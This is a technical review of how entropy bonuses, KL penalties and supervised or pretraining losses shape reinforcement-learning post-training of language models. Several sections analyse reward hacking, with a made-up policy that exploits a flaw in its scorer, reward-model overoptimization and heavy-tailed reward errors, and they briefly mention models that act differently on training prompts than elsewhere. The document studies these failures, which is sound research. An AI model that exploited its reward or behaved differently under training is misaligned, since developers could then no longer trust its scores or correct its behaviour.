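An agent playing an Atari game chooses among about ten actions, so its entropy can't exceed about 2.3 nats, and a random button press usually leaves the game playable. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can reach 11.9 nats, but at most positions only a few of those tokens make sense, so an entropy bonus can push probability onto tokens that don't. Baker and colleagues had encountered a milder form of this problem in Minecraft, where they replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from human play.

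A language model can gain entropy most easily by giving probability to tokens that make no sense. In the earlier 90/10 example, making both tokens equally likely, which might be useful exploration, adds 0.37 nats of entropy. Spreading just 5% of the probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary adds 0.78 nats.

Even a small chance of sampling an invalid token at each step adds up over a long answer. Huang and colleagues point out that if the bonus moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to invalid tokens at each step, the chance of writing $T$ tokens without an invalid one is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a 512-token answer has a 60% chance of containing no invalid tokens, and an 8,192-token answer has a 0.03% chance.

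This arithmetic assumes that one bad token ruins the answer, but a model can often recover from a stray word. A leak of that size also wouldn't show up directly in test scores, because Huang and colleagues sampled test answers only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, which excludes rare junk. It could only do damage during training, when they sampled from the full distribution and stray tokens would have made otherwise correct reasoning fail.

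The entropy bonus grows relative to the reward as answers get longer. Huang and colleagues averaged both the PPO loss and the entropy over tokens, but dividing both by the same number leaves their relative size unchanged, so the bonus still counts as a sum over the whole answer. At a weight of 0.01, one extra nat at every position is worth 0.32 points in a 32-token answer and 5.12 points in a 512-token answer, while a correct answer is worth 1 point at either length.

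Shen's theory has the same dependence on length. It bounds how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best reward, and part of that bound is

$$\lambda\left(T\log|\mathcal{A}| - \log N^*\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the vocabulary size and $N^*$ the number of best answers. With $\lambda = 0.002$, 3,072 tokens and a single best answer, this comes to about 73 points, although the reward can't exceed 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at realistic lengths, but it does show that the potential harm grows with the vocabulary and the length of the answer, and shrinks when many answers are equally good. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were.

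### Explosions at small weights

Experiments confirm that the usable range of weights is narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math with two different weights on the entropy bonus. At 0.001, the bonus barely affected entropy, which still collapsed early. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. The policy then gave nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, even for the first word of an answer, and wrote meaningless strings.

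Jin and colleagues trained the same model on different problems. An entropy bonus weight of 0.001 lessened the entropy collapse, but doubling it to 0.002 made entropy climb steadily late in training.

An entropy explosion is hard to reverse once it starts, which is probably why it is so sudden. An incoherent policy gets every answer wrong, so the only remaining gradient comes from the entropy bonus.

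Huang and colleagues varied the maximum answer length on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With an entropy bonus weighted at 0.01, accuracy was 30 points below ordinary PPO at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it was zero, 64.1 points below ordinary PPO. Weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped at the shortest limits. On MATH, a set of competition problems, every weight they tried lowered accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

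A constant weight can also stop working partway through a run. Shen found that a bonus held entropy steady for roughly the first 200 steps, but then entropy began to fluctuate wildly and accuracy stopped improving.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure outside math, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning to answer questions with a search tool. In the first run, which had no entropy bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. In a later run, a large bonus made the policy write incoherent noise, and Verma writes that the model "games the entropy bonus".

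That description fits the usual definition of reward exploitation. Entropy is a proxy for useful exploration, and the policy raised entropy without exploring anything useful. But the account omits the bonus weights and is inconsistent about a run with a smaller bonus. According to the main text, entropy collapsed again in that run, but according to an appendix table, it exploded more slowly.

### Restricting the bonus

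Researchers have addressed problems with the entropy bonus in three ways, often in combination. They limit it to plausible tokens, adjust its weight to keep entropy near a target, or apply it only where the policy's entropy is already high.

Huang and colleagues compute entropy only over a set of plausible tokens $V_t$, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The bonus at one position is

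$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{\log|V_t|}\; H(\tilde{p}_t)$$

where $\tilde{p}_t$ are the rescaled probabilities. Moving probability to a token outside the set doesn't change $\tilde{p}_t$, so the policy gains nothing by it. The fraction in front keeps the maximum bonus the same whatever the size of the set.

One version, TRE-K, always uses the two most likely tokens. The fraction is then about 17, so the bonus pushes hard toward giving them equal probability, even where the second choice is clearly wrong. On Countdown, this made training unstable. The other version, TRE-P, uses the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability. If a single token reaches 99%, the set contains only that token and the bonus disappears. TRE-P was more stable and scored higher in five of six comparisons.

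Shen's method, AEnt, is far less selective. For one model, it excluded only the least likely third of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that would leave 100,000 eligible for the bonus, including most of the tokens that make no sense in context. The maximum entropy would drop only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats.

AEnt also adjusts the weight $\lambda$, raising it when entropy falls below a chosen band, such as 0.15 to 0.24, and lowering it when entropy rises above the band. In one test, this gave similar accuracy to a constant weight but prevented an entropy explosion that had filled the answers with repeated reasoning. Jin and colleagues used a simpler rule from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). The rule applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target. It increases the weight by a fixed step each time that happens and decreases it otherwise.

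SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces the bonus with a penalty on the distance from a target:

$$L = \beta\left(\bar{H} - H_{\text{start}}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the current average entropy and $H_{\text{start}}$ is its value before training. Minimizing this loss has the same effect as a bonus with weight $2\beta(H_{\text{start}} - \bar{H})$. The bonus shrinks as entropy approaches $H_{\text{start}}$ and becomes a penalty above it, so the loss does not push the policy to become more random than it was at the start.

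SIREN computes $\bar{H}$ only over plausible tokens, and only at the positions where the policy's entropy is highest. Most words in a math solution only complete a sentence, and the policy gives them probabilities near 1. Entropy is highest at words that set the direction of the argument. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives "first", "because" and "however" as examples. A bonus at every position would make the routine words less predictable, with little benefit.

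*Reasoning with Exploration* instead adds entropy to the advantage but blocks the gradient through the entropy term, so the policy learns more from tokens where it is uncertain without being directly trained to stay uncertain. Jin and colleagues found that this method made entropy collapse slightly worse.

Developers can also slow entropy collapse without adding a loss term. They can raise PPO's upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, or restrict updates on the tokens that concentrate probability most.

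The table compares accuracy without a bonus, with a plain bonus over the whole vocabulary, and with a repaired bonus. The first three rows are averages over several math tests.

| Model and test | Repair | No bonus | Plain bonus | Repaired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six math tests | AEnt | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, six math tests | AEnt | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
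| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five math tests | SIREN | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | TRE-P | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | TRE-P | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | TRE-P | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | TRE-P | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

At a well-chosen weight, the plain bonus raised or lowered accuracy by less than a point, but it saved some time. In the first row, it reached GRPO's best score in 49 GPU hours, compared with 57 for GRPO and 35 for AEnt.

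The repairs scored 0.8 to 2.9 points higher than no bonus. These gains are consistent but small, and some of the difference may be noise. Shen picked the checkpoint with the highest average test score for each method, which favors the method whose scores fluctuate most. AEnt's lead over GRPO on AIME 2024 in the first row amounts to three more correct answers in 120 attempts.

SIREN's parts also depend on one another. Its average fell to 43.1 without the restriction to plausible tokens and to 44.0 without the restriction to uncertain positions, both slightly below the average for training with no bonus. Without the target, the average fell to 30.6, even at a weight of 0.0001, because entropy exploded again.

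### What entropy preserves

High entropy preserves variety. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy bonus weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002 and measured the share of word sequences in its answers that were unique. During training, this share rose and fell with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

An entropy bonus also seems to preserve calibration. Before training, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. After GRPO, it gave high probabilities to both, and the gap had narrowed. The negative weight, which speeds up entropy collapse, strengthened this effect, while the positive weights weakened it. A user who relies on the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check would benefit from a bonus even if accuracy stayed the same.

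Results are mixed for the range of problems the model can solve. The next table gives the average share of correct answers and pass@64 for the same model, which Jin and colleagues trained only on math. "Other" is the average of LiveCodeBench (coding) and IF-Eval (instruction following).

| Training | Final entropy | Math, average | Math, pass@64 | Other, average | Other, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
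| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| The same with a bonus, target 0.20 | 0.20 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 19.2 | 51.0 |
| The same with a bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |

With four updates per batch, the bonus raised pass@64 on math by 0.8 or 2.5 points, depending on the target. But GRPO with one update per batch and no bonus did even better. Reusing each batch less often may therefore be an easier way to preserve pass@64, though the reward improves more slowly.

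On the other two tests, the bonus lowered both measures. The drop was largest in coding, where the average share of correct answers fell from 12.4% to 6.3% with the higher target. Across all the training methods Jin and colleagues compared, higher entropy was associated with lower average accuracy on LiveCodeBench (rank correlation −0.89). An entropy bonus is therefore a doubtful remedy for the alignment tax, as expected of a term that acts only on the training prompts.

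On math, entropy correlated only weakly with average accuracy, from −0.15 to 0.42 across five tests. The correlations with pass@64 were higher, from 0.13 to 0.59, as one would expect if entropy mainly affects variety. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, entropy correlated negatively with pass@64 on three of the five tests, at −0.26 or lower.

A model's uncertainty about a question is also a weak predictor of whether it will answer correctly. Jin and colleagues measured how unpredictable the words of each math problem were to the model and compared this with the model's success rate. The average rank correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.21 for Llama.

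SIREN's results suggest that a more selective bonus better preserves a model's ability to solve problems when given many attempts, though not on every test. Its lead in pass@k grew with the number of samples on the easier math tests. On AIME 2024, its pass@k was slightly lower than that of some other methods, even though its average accuracy was the highest.

### Effects on a flawed reward

None of these experiments tests whether an entropy bonus makes reward exploitation more or less likely. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude the question and treat the reward as the true goal. The math experiments compare final answers with known solutions, which leaves the policy little to exploit.

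Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to follow instructions, using a learned reward model and no KL penalty. TRE-P raised the average reward from 3.24 to 3.88, by far its largest gain. But they measured that gain with the same reward model they had trained on, whose scores normally lie between −3.5 and 4.0. No person or second model judged the answers, so an average this close to the top could mean either that broader exploration found better answers or that it found answers the reward model overrates.

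An entropy bonus could either reduce or increase reward hacking. It keeps the policy from committing completely to one exploit, but it also leads the policy to try more unusual answers, and training can reinforce a rare exploit only after it appears in a sample. Once the exploit is common, continuing to sample honest answers doesn't correct the problem by itself. If the scorer gives both the same reward, training favors neither, and if it scores the exploit higher, the honest answers get negative advantages. Continuing to sample honest answers helps only after the developers repair the scorer, because the corrected reward can then reinforce them.

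## How each added term changes the best policy

A training run's outcome depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the stopping point as well as the objective. To isolate the objective's effect, one can work out which policy would maximize it if the policy could assign any probabilities to its outputs.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is a good answer like the ones in the demonstrations, B is a dull answer, and C exploits a flaw in the scorer. In this made-up example, C scores 2 points higher than A. If the scorer is a reward model, that lead wrongly predicts that a labeler would prefer C to A 88% of the time.

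| Objective | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0) | C (reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Reward alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward and KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Reward and KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Reward, KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) and entropy bonus ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 44% | 13% | 42% |
| Reward and supervised loss on A, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 10% | 0% | 90% |
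| Reward, KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) and supervised loss on A ($\gamma = 0.2$) | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Reward and supervised loss on the reference model's responses, weight 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 79% |
| Reward and pretraining loss, any weight | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the reward alone, the best policy always writes C. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes this collapse in general, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it.

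### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the policy maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

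$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the reward multiplies A's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and C's by $e^6 \approx 403$ before the division by $Z$. C started out 60 times less likely than A, and the two end up nearly equal.

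The odds of C against A are $e^{2/\beta}/60$, so a small change in $\beta$ can change them greatly. C overtakes A once $\beta$ falls below about 0.49, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 8 million times as likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the policy concentrates on one response in the same way when the reward model is perfectly accurate. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both the same probability, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes the popular one 99.9999% of the time.

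*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the KL optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model does, and takes this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak in practice. At $\beta = 0.05$, A has a probability of about 3 in $10^{16}$, so nobody would ever sample it.

The KL penalty is much more effective when the exploit earns the same reward as the honest answer, not a higher one, as often happens with a right-or-wrong checker. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then the same for both, so A stays 60 times as likely as C at every $\beta$. Li and colleagues describe this as a filter, because training removes rejected responses but leaves the proportions among accepted ones unchanged. Preserving those proportions helps only if the reference model rarely uses the exploit.

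### An extra entropy bonus

The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's responses. The sum is the negative of the *cross-entropy*. An extra entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ raises the total weight on entropy to $\alpha + \beta$ and leaves the weight on the other part at $\beta$. The same derivation then gives

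$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

In the example, the bonus triples the share of the dull answer but lowers the exploit's share only from 46% to 42%. It reduces the reward's factor in favor of C from 55 to 7.4, but it also reduces the reference model's factor in favor of A from 60 to 7.7, so the two changes almost cancel. Raising $\beta$ to 1 instead would reduce the reward's factor by the same amount but keep the reference model's factor at 60, and the exploit's share would fall to 9%.

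Slocum and colleagues observe that the extra bonus has the same effect as sampling whole responses from the KL optimum at a higher temperature, in this case 2. This flattens the distribution but doesn't change which responses are more likely than others, so if the exploit is already the most likely response, it stays the most likely however large the bonus is.

The bonus also makes meaningless responses more likely. Suppose the policy could also write a million of them, each with zero reward and a reference probability of $10^{-12}$. Their combined probability would be about one in 10 million with the KL penalty alone, and 17% with the bonus added. Large vocabularies cause the same problem at the level of single tokens. The bonuses that developers usually add to the loss act on single tokens, so the formula describes them only approximately.

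### A supervised loss on the same prompt

Now drop the KL penalty and add a supervised loss on A with weight $\gamma$, so that the policy maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \gamma\log\pi(A)$$

Moving a small amount of probability $\epsilon$ from C to A lowers expected reward by $2\epsilon$ and raises the supervised term by $\gamma\epsilon/\pi(A)$. The two changes balance when $\pi(A) = \gamma/2$, so at $\gamma = 0.2$, A has a probability of 10% and the exploit has 90%. The exploit disappears only when $\gamma$ reaches 2, the reward gap between C and A. This threshold scales with the reward, so multiplying every reward by 10 would raise it to 20.

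The supervised loss guarantees A a minimum probability even when $\gamma$ is small, because $\log\pi(A)$ falls without limit as $\pi(A)$ approaches zero. At $\gamma = 0.03$, A keeps a probability of 1.5%, which gives a 62% chance that at least one of 64 samples is A. A supervised loss can therefore improve pass@k by keeping a good answer available, even while nearly every response is an exploit.

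Combining the two terms works better than using either alone. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the exploit's share is 32%, compared with 46% under the KL penalty alone and 90% under the supervised loss alone. The KL penalty discourages C because the reference model rarely writes it, and the supervised loss can then shift probability toward A. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, justify the supervised loss differently, as protection against errors in the reward model.

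If C only ties with A, the gap is zero, and any positive $\gamma$ makes A the only response at the optimum. Replaying past successes is riskier in this case. Both answers earn the same reward, so the replay loss alone determines their probabilities, and the best policy matches their proportions in the store. If the store contains three exploits for every honest answer, the best policy exploits the checker 75% of the time.

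### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which of them supplies the samples:

$$\text{reverse: } \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right], \qquad \text{forward: } \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

where $q$ is the distribution the policy should stay close to. Reverse KL is large when the policy writes things that $q$ would hardly ever produce, and forward KL is large when the policy has nearly stopped writing things that $q$ does produce. Suppose the policy drops B and keeps A and C in their original proportions. Its reverse KL from the reference model is only 0.49, but its forward KL is infinite.

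The added terms divide up as follows:

| Added term | Direction | Distribution $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in PPO | Reverse | Reference model |
| Entropy bonus | Reverse | Uniform distribution |
| KL estimate in GRPO's loss | Forward, at each token | Reference model |
| Supervised loss on demonstrations | Forward | Demonstrations |
| Replay of past successes | Forward | Stored answers |
| Pretraining loss | Forward | Pretraining text |

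A supervised loss can be treated as forward KL because $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log\pi(y)]$ differs from $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ only by the entropy of $q$, which training can't change. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that if every reward is zero, reinforcement learning with a forward KL penalty reduces to supervised training on the reference model's samples.

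*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy under a forward KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z^* - r(y)}$$

where $Z^*$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) had studied the same kind of objective for game-playing programs. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the example, the exploit gets 79%, far more than the 46% under reverse KL. If each response were a single token, and ignoring clipping and the scaling of advantages, GRPO's version of the penalty would lead to the 79% and PPO's to the 46%.

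*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when a reward is present, how many good responses the best policy keeps depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and the size of the reward differences. With a weak penalty, both forward and reverse KL tend to concentrate the policy on a single kind of response. Textbooks often call forward KL *mode-covering*, because it spreads probability over everything $q$ contains, and reverse KL *mode-seeking*, because it can settle on one part of $q$. These labels describe a policy whose only goal is to match $q$, so they are a poor guide once a reward is added.

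They do so at different speeds, however. According to a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), the share left for everything except the top-scoring response under forward KL is at most

$$\frac{\beta\left(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)\right)}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the top response's lead over the runner-up. In the example this is 25%, close to the actual 21%. The remaining share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially. At $\beta = 0.05$, A keeps 1.5% under forward KL and practically nothing under reverse KL. So forward KL is better at keeping a good answer alive under a weak penalty, while reverse KL is better at holding down a rare exploit under a strong one.

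Experiments on math don't settle whether forward or reverse KL is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports better results with forward KL, but its $q$ was a modified copy of the current policy rather than a frozen reference model, and strict imitation of that copy was undesirable. The choice of $q$ may therefore matter as much as the direction of the KL.

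Forgetting also depends on what $q$ contains. In ordinary SFT, $q$ is the new data, so covering it does nothing for old abilities. SFT therefore may not forget less than reinforcement learning, though Lambert notes that one might expect it to because forward KL is supposed to cover everything. When pretraining text is replayed, $q$ does contain the old abilities.

### A loss on text from other contexts

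Suppose the policy is a huge table with a separate row of probabilities for every context, and that developers can set each row freely. The objective with a pretraining loss is then

$$J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[J_{\text{RL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]}_{\text{rows for RL prompts}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\,w}\left[\log\pi(w\mid c)\right]}_{\text{rows for pretraining contexts}}$$

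where $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the reward with any KL penalty or entropy bonus, $c$ is the beginning of a pretraining passage and $w$ is the word that follows it. If no passage begins like one of the prompts, the two parts have no row in common, and the best policy maximizes each separately. The exploit's share on the example prompt is the same at $\gamma = 0$, at InstructGPT's 27.8 and at a million. It is 100% with the reward alone and 46% with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$.

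The policy can therefore translate French as well as before and still exploit the scorer on every training prompt. Translation and reading tests resemble pretraining text, so their scores recover when the pretraining loss repairs the rows for that kind of text, but this does not change the rows where the policy earns reward through the exploit.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus have the opposite limitation, since they assign no value to anything in the French rows. This fits InstructGPT's sweeps, in which neither the pretraining loss nor a stronger KL penalty could replace the other.

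A dataset's effect depends on the contexts it contains, not on its name. A web page with a question much like a training prompt and a good answer beneath it acts as a demonstration. In a tabular policy, ChatGLM's demonstrations of how to state its name would not affect how it pads an essay.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger version of this separation for reinforcement learning on many prompts. If each prompt has its own parameters, the other prompts affect neither its optimum nor any update toward it. This also holds with Adam, because it keeps separate statistics for each weight. The same reasoning applies if the other contexts use a supervised loss instead of a reward.

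### What real networks add

Unlike a tabular policy, a language model uses the same weights in every context, so a pretraining loss can influence exploitation in at least three ways.

Limited capacity can force a compromise between tasks. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies several linear regression tasks that share one layer. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its own optimum without affecting the others. If it is narrower, the tasks can interfere. A large language model can probably learn both to write fluent French and to pad its answers, so limited capacity alone is unlikely to remove a simple exploit like padding. A very small model may have to lose one ability to keep another, as Marek and colleagues' 6-million-parameter model did with English and Spanish.

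Training also stops before the policy reaches its optimum. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the best policy in the example would give C a higher probability than A even if the reference model gave C a probability of only $10^{-40}$. Yet labelers rated the trained policies best at about that value of $\beta$. Either training ended far from the optimum or exploits with such a large lead were rare. A pretraining loss can delay exploitation by taking up part of each update. A comparison after a fixed number of updates would then show less exploitation, even though the optimum is unchanged and a longer run might show just as much as without the loss.

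Finally, what the model learns in one context generalizes to others. A small step on the pretraining loss changes the log-probability of the exploit in proportion to

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(C\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\big\rangle\Big]$$

where $z$ is a pretraining passage and the angle brackets denote the inner product of two gradients. The expression is zero when the two contexts share no weights. It is negative when the changes that make ordinary text more likely also make the exploit less likely, and positive when the exploit resembles ordinary text.

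In multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, sharing weights across problems spread a common exploit but suppressed varied ones. Giving each problem its own copy of the network stopped the spread and kept accuracy at 95.9%. With varied exploits, a KL penalty of 0.3 canceled the suppression and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the policy back to the original mix of right and wrong answers. The training included no pretraining loss, so these numbers are no basis for predicting how much such a loss would help a language model.

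The inner product suggests that pretraining text should work best against exploits that look nothing like normal writing, such as strings of symbols that a grader wrongly scores highly. It should work less well against padding, flattery or confident errors, which are common on the web. If a model has learned to behave one way on training prompts and another way elsewhere, as some trained models have, the gradients from the two contexts may hardly interact.

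## Whether added terms stop the overoptimization of a reward model

Training rarely reaches the best policy for its objective, so formulas for that policy can't show how much an added term helps in practice. Testing this requires a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. If the term works, that measure should not fall as the proxy reward rises.

### A gold reward in place of people

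People would have to judge thousands of responses at many points in many training runs to supply the second measure, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward, or *gold reward*. They labeled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then used PPO to train a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, to raise a proxy's score, and recorded the gold score during training.

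The gold reward first rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,d^*$. If the formula still holds further out, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

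The design captures only the proxy's errors in predicting the gold model. If labelers reward the wrong thing, as they may have done with InstructGPT's hedging, the gold reward is wrong in the same way.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then added one at several strengths. At a given divergence, the penalized policy had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty may just make training more efficient at raising the proxy, since the KL optimum is by definition the policy with the highest proxy reward for its divergence. The penalized runs followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence but ended at an earlier point on it, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping.

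The penalty is still useful if it makes the policy settle near the peak gold reward. But a developer who can't measure the gold reward doesn't know which coefficient will do that, just as they don't know at which step to stop training. Gao and colleagues also caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the starting policy, and they could not explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

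Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, using a loss that already includes an implicit KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula of Gao and colleagues to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic fit. In the same paper, adding a correction for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

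### When rare errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely, depending on how often the reward model makes very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. For example, suppose a share $1/t^3$ of the original model's responses score above $t$ by mistake, so that one response in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 attempts gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003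 nats. The other 99,999 responses are exactly what the original model would have written, so the true reward hardly changes. If the share above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats, large enough for a KL penalty to discourage it.

A supervised loss is weaker here because its penalty doesn't depend on how improbable the exploit was. If a policy that always gave the demonstrated answer now gives a different one once in 100,000 attempts, the log-probability of the demonstration falls by 0.00001, whatever the policy writes instead.

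Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, though one result on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that produced the best of these in 1% of its outputs would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised its reward by less than 0.03 points, too little to justify the divergence. A stronger search might still find worse errors.

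Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Gao and colleagues instead observed the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the independence assumption fails. For instance, a reward model might misjudge only middling answers, and would then give its highest scores to the ones it overrates. So a KL penalty can work when errors are light-tailed, but it isn't guaranteed to. A right-or-wrong checker can't have heavy-tailed errors, since its reward never exceeds 1.

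### A supervised loss as built-in pessimism

The best theoretical case for a supervised term comes from Liu and colleagues. They ask which policy would do best if the reward model were as unfavorable to it as the data allow:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + L_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\right\}$$

Here $y$ is the policy's response, $y_0$ is a response from some baseline policy, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward function $r$ fits people's comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The inner minimization finds a reward function that fits the comparisons but scores the policy's responses low. If the data contain nothing like a response, that reward function can score it low with little increase in $L_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$, so training doesn't push the policy to write it.

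Searching over reward functions for every candidate policy would be impractical. The proof removes the search in three steps:

1. Under regularity conditions on the set of reward functions, the order of max and min can be swapped without changing the solution. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is then the KL optimum $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its value is $\beta\log Z$ minus the baseline's reward $r(x,y_0)$.
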